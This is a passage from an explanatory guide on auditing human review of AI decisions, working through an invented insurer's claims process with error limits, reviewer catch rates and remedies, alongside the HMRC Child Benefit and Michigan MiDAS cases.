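
HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, instead compared a new check with its past results. In a 2024 pilot, it used travel records to look for people who had moved abroad but still claimed Child Benefit, a payment to families, and suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 61% of these claimants were ineligible, compared with 50% in HMRC's other Child Benefit checks. HMRC took this as support for immediate suspension, but nearly four in ten claimants went without money they were entitled to until they had proved their case.

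The invented insurer can base its error limit on the harm wrong decisions do to customers. If a wrong denial costs a customer $3,000 on average, each percentage point of wrong denials costs 1,200 customers a total of $3.6 million a year. The board then chooses a limit it would be willing to defend to those customers, such as a final error rate of 2%, with a stricter limit for claims where the home is uninhabitable. If last year's rate was 6%, a target of "no worse than last year" would allow 7,200 wrong decisions.

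The limit on final errors determines the catch rate that reviewers need:

Minimum catch rate = 1 − [limit − (1 − AI's error rate) × false override rate] / AI's error rate

With an AI error rate of 4% and a false override rate of 0.5%, reviewers must catch 62% of errors to meet the 2% limit. If a model update raised the AI's error rate to 8%, they would need to catch 81%, so a fixed catch-rate target would go out of date whenever the model's error rate changed.

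The insurer must also decide how to treat uncertainty. For an audit of 400 claims and a 2% limit, it could agree on these responses:

| Wrong decisions found | 95% interval for the final error rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Entirely below 2% | Continue, and repeat the audit next year |
| 3 to 14 | Includes 2% | Audit more claims, and correct known faults meanwhile |
| 15 or more | Entirely above 2% | Choose a remedy within 30 days |

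### Finding out why reviewers miss errors

Suppose the audit finds 24 wrong decisions, or 6%. Reviewers caught two of the AI's 16 errors, a catch rate of 12.5%, with an interval of about 2% to 38%. Ten of their 12 overrides were wrong. The upper limit for the share of correct overrides is 48%, which is less than half, so the review is probably making decisions worse.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier. It divides the knowledge condition into three steps. The relevant information must be available, reviewers must notice it, and they must interpret it correctly. The table shows how to use the four conditions to diagnose problems in claims review.

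| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Auditors find the error in the full file but not in what the reviewer's screen showed | Show the missing document beside the recommendation |
| Too little time | The catch rate falls when queues grow, and rises when reviewers get longer | Fewer cases per reviewer |
| No authority | Reviewers say they saw the error, or supervisors often reverse their overrides | Written authority, and no penalty for disagreeing |
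| Poor training | Misses involve the same few rules, even with the AI's advice hidden and plenty of time | Training on those rules, or a clearer manual |
| Undetectable errors | Experts with the full file miss them too; only new evidence reveals them | Collect that evidence, or change the model |
| Deference to the AI | Reviewers decide correctly when the advice is hidden and wrongly when they see it | Have reviewers decide before they see the advice |

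The insurer's wrong overrides suggest that poor training is the more likely problem, though a team can have several at once. Reviewers who deferred to the AI, or lacked authority, would rarely override anything. Reviewers who believed that every stain meant a slow leak would accept wrong denials and also overturn correct payments.

To test this, the insurer could assign 120 planted errors at random to four groups of 30. Suppose reviewers catch four under normal conditions, five with the advice hidden, seven with half an hour per case and 19 with a one-page guide to the exclusions. The guide is clearly the best of the three changes. The insurer should also plant some correct recommendations to check whether the guide merely makes reviewers object more often.

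### The insurer's options

The table compares the options for a year of 120,000 claims. The first two rows follow from the error rates above, and the others depend on invented assumptions that the insurer would have to test.

| Option | Assumption | Wrong decisions | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | | 7,200 | 36,000 |
| Drop the review | | 4,800 | 0 |
| Have a second person check every override | They are right 97% of the time | About 4,300 | 37,800 |
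| Halve each reviewer's caseload | Catch rate of 50%, false override rate of 1% | About 3,550 | 72,000 |
| Review only claims with handwritten invoices | Reviewers correct 480 errors there and add 180 | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Add a second automated check | It flags 6,000 claims, including half of the AI's errors; experienced staff decide these | About 2,580 | 3,000 |
| Correct one fault in the model | This removes 1,500 errors; the review stays as it is | About 5,700 | 36,000 |
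| Suspend the AI | Staff take half an hour per claim | Unknown | 60,000 |

Checking the overrides is a good emergency measure because it prevents most of the damage that reviewers do and needs only 1,800 extra hours. Halving the caseload is expensive, and if the real problem is training, it may achieve much less than is assumed in the table.

No single option meets the 2% limit of 2,400 wrong decisions. Correcting the model and adding the automated check would together leave about 1,830 if the check still found half of the remaining errors. The check should work differently from the main system, because a second language model might misread the same invoice. A simple rule that looks for "burst" or "split" in claims denied as slow leaks would make different mistakes.

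Suspending the AI is the safest choice only if staff can decide claims better than it does, and this team has given little reason to think so. The insurer also has only 36,000 of the 60,000 staff hours it would need, so customers would have to wait. A narrower pause would hold only the AI's denials for experienced staff to review.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) advises firms to establish who can pause a system and how quickly. They should also set conditions for restarting it. HMRC stopped opening enquiries in October 2025 and resumed in March 2026 with 50 a week, quality checks on every case and a month for claimants to reply before it suspended payments. HMRC's chief executive reported that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by late July were ineligible, up from 39% in the first launch (Marks, 2026). But HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries,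 so the final share could be quite different.

### Whether to drop a review that does not work

The case for dropping the insurer's review is that it takes 36,000 hours a year, adds 2,400 wrong decisions and makes a faulty system look safer than it is. The UK's new rules on automated decisions make this choice easier. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) suggests that firms may no longer need to involve a person before a decision is made unless they use sensitive data. According to EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, firms can comply either by making the review meaningful or by treating the decision as fully automated and providing the safeguards.

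But safeguards that depend on complaints do not help customers who never complain. Reviewers may also notice a new kind of fraud or a sudden fault after an update, and an average catch rate hardly reflects this. Training can improve poor reviewing, whereas a firm that disbands its review team may struggle to rebuild it.

HMRC's experience shows the risk of dropping a check for convenience. In the pilot, experienced staff looked for evidence of UK employment in payroll records before contacting claimants, which removed 12% of the matches. For the full launch in August 2025, HMRC had to use temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them, so it moved it to the end of the process. By October, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. When it brought back a simpler version of the check, about 22% of these claimants got their payments back automatically. HMRC told the National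 Audit Office that staff, not software, had decided on each suspension, so human involvement did not make up for the missing check.

The insurer can better justify dropping part of its review because it has measured the review's effect. It could keep reviewing claims with handwritten invoices, where reviewers correct more errors than they add, and let the AI decide the rest where the law allows. It would still need to audit random samples of the automated decisions, since the AI's error rate could rise without anyone noticing.

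### Finding and correcting past errors

Fixing the process doesn't help customers who have already received a wrong decision, but the sampled errors can help the firm find them. Suppose that in five of the 14 errors reviewers missed, the claim was denied as a slow leak although the invoice described a burst pipe. Each sampled claim represents 300 claims, so about 1,500 customers may have had the same error, although the interval runs from about 500 to 3,500.

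1. Describe the fault in terms that staff can search for, such as denials under exclusion 4b where the extracted invoice text includes "burst" or "split".
2. Find the first model version or prompt that produced the fault, and search every decision since then.
3. Decide a random sample of the other slow-leak denials again, to see what the search missed.
4. Give the matching claims to people who did not make the original decisions.
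5. Pay what the insurer owes with interest, and correct any other records that relied on the denial, such as a fraud flag.
6. Tell each customer what went wrong, what the insurer has changed and how to claim for further losses.

The insurer should also reopen all 3,600 overrides. This would take 1,800 hours and probably find about 3,000 errors, far more per hour than rechecking the 116,400 accepted recommendations would. It should decide beforehand not to reclaim money it paid by mistake, or customers will dread hearing from it.

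Michigan's unemployment agency made this kind of correction. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a computer program called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. It later reopened 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Original decision | Cases reopened | Fraud findings reversed |
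|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings and began refunding more than $20.8 million. In most of these cases, the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so the lower reversal rate in the second row does not prove that they caught errors.

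Many of the investigators' errors came from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter and wrongly concluding that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement, 72% of which involved this error. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures.

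The correction was slow. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 but did not finish the review until two years later. The state agreed to pay a further $20 million in damages only in 2022, after a seven-year legal battle, according to Michigan Public's *State says it will pay $20 million to people wrongly accused* (2022). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) put the wait for this settlement at nearly nine years.

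HMRC acted faster. By mid-November 2025, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments using payroll records, and it eventually confirmed that about 14,400 of the 23,700 claimants whose cases it had closed were eligible. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200. The total may be low because losses were small or because few people knew how to claim. An insurer can avoid this uncertainty by adding interest automatically, so that customers don't have to claim it.

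### Who runs the audit and who acts on it

The head of claims should not run the audit, because the results reflect on their own management. An internal audit team can run it and report directly to the board's audit committee. A small firm can hire an outside claims expert. The auditors' pay should not depend on claims costs, or they might hesitate to find that the insurer should have paid a claim. EthicAI also recommends independence from commercial targets, though it sells independent assurance and so has an interest in the advice.

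Gaube and colleagues' framework helps to assign the work that follows. It separates three layers of oversight:

| Layer | What it covers | The insurer's task after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Individual outputs, before they cause harm | Reviewers hold any claim that matches the known fault |
| Systemic | Patterns across many cases, and changes to the system or the work | The head of claims changes the training, caseload or model |
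| Compliance | Legal and contractual duties | The compliance officer corrects inaccurate statements about human review and enforces the vendor's contract |

Telling reviewers to be more careful is a common but mistaken response to a systemic problem, because reviewers can't change their caseload, rewrite the manual or correct the model. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to four fields. In hiring, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This suggests that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show that using the template reduces errors.

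Someone senior must also be responsible for the result. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of its check, and operational staff agreed at a workshop to remove the payroll step. At the insurer, the head of claims could propose a remedy and a deadline, and the auditors would test the review again afterwards. Only the board committee should be able to accept a result that breaches the limit, and it should record its reasons.

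### When managers use the rates as targets

Reviewers who know that their manager judges them by their catch rate can raise it most easily by overriding the AI more often. Each reviewer sees about 240 AI errors and 5,760 correct recommendations a year. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% would correct another 24 errors. But if the false override rate rose from 0.5% to 1%, the reviewer would also override about 29 more correct recommendations, leaving customers slightly worse off.

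Managers should therefore look at both rates together. They also need to change any speed targets that conflict with careful review. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. A reviewer who must finish 500 cases a month will probably put meeting that target ahead of a request to read more carefully.

### Checking whether reviewers are losing their skills

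Reviewers who rely on an AI for years may become worse at deciding claims themselves, and new staff may never learn how. EthicAI calls this skill erosion and recommends regular skill checks and "AI-off" drills, in which staff work without the system. It argues that this risk exists but does not measure it.

The insurer can measure any loss of skill by repeating its hidden-advice trial on 1,000 claims each year and comparing the results. Samples of this size would usually detect a fall of about 3.5 percentage points. The claims should be of similar difficulty each year, because a fall caused by harder claims could look like a loss of skill.

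If staff became less skilled at deciding claims without AI, suspending the AI would be riskier because they would make more mistakes when they took over. The audit could also become less reliable if the insurer recruits its auditors from among its reviewers, since they may eventually lack the experience to make reliable reference decisions. Having some auditors regularly decide new claims without AI would help preserve that skill.
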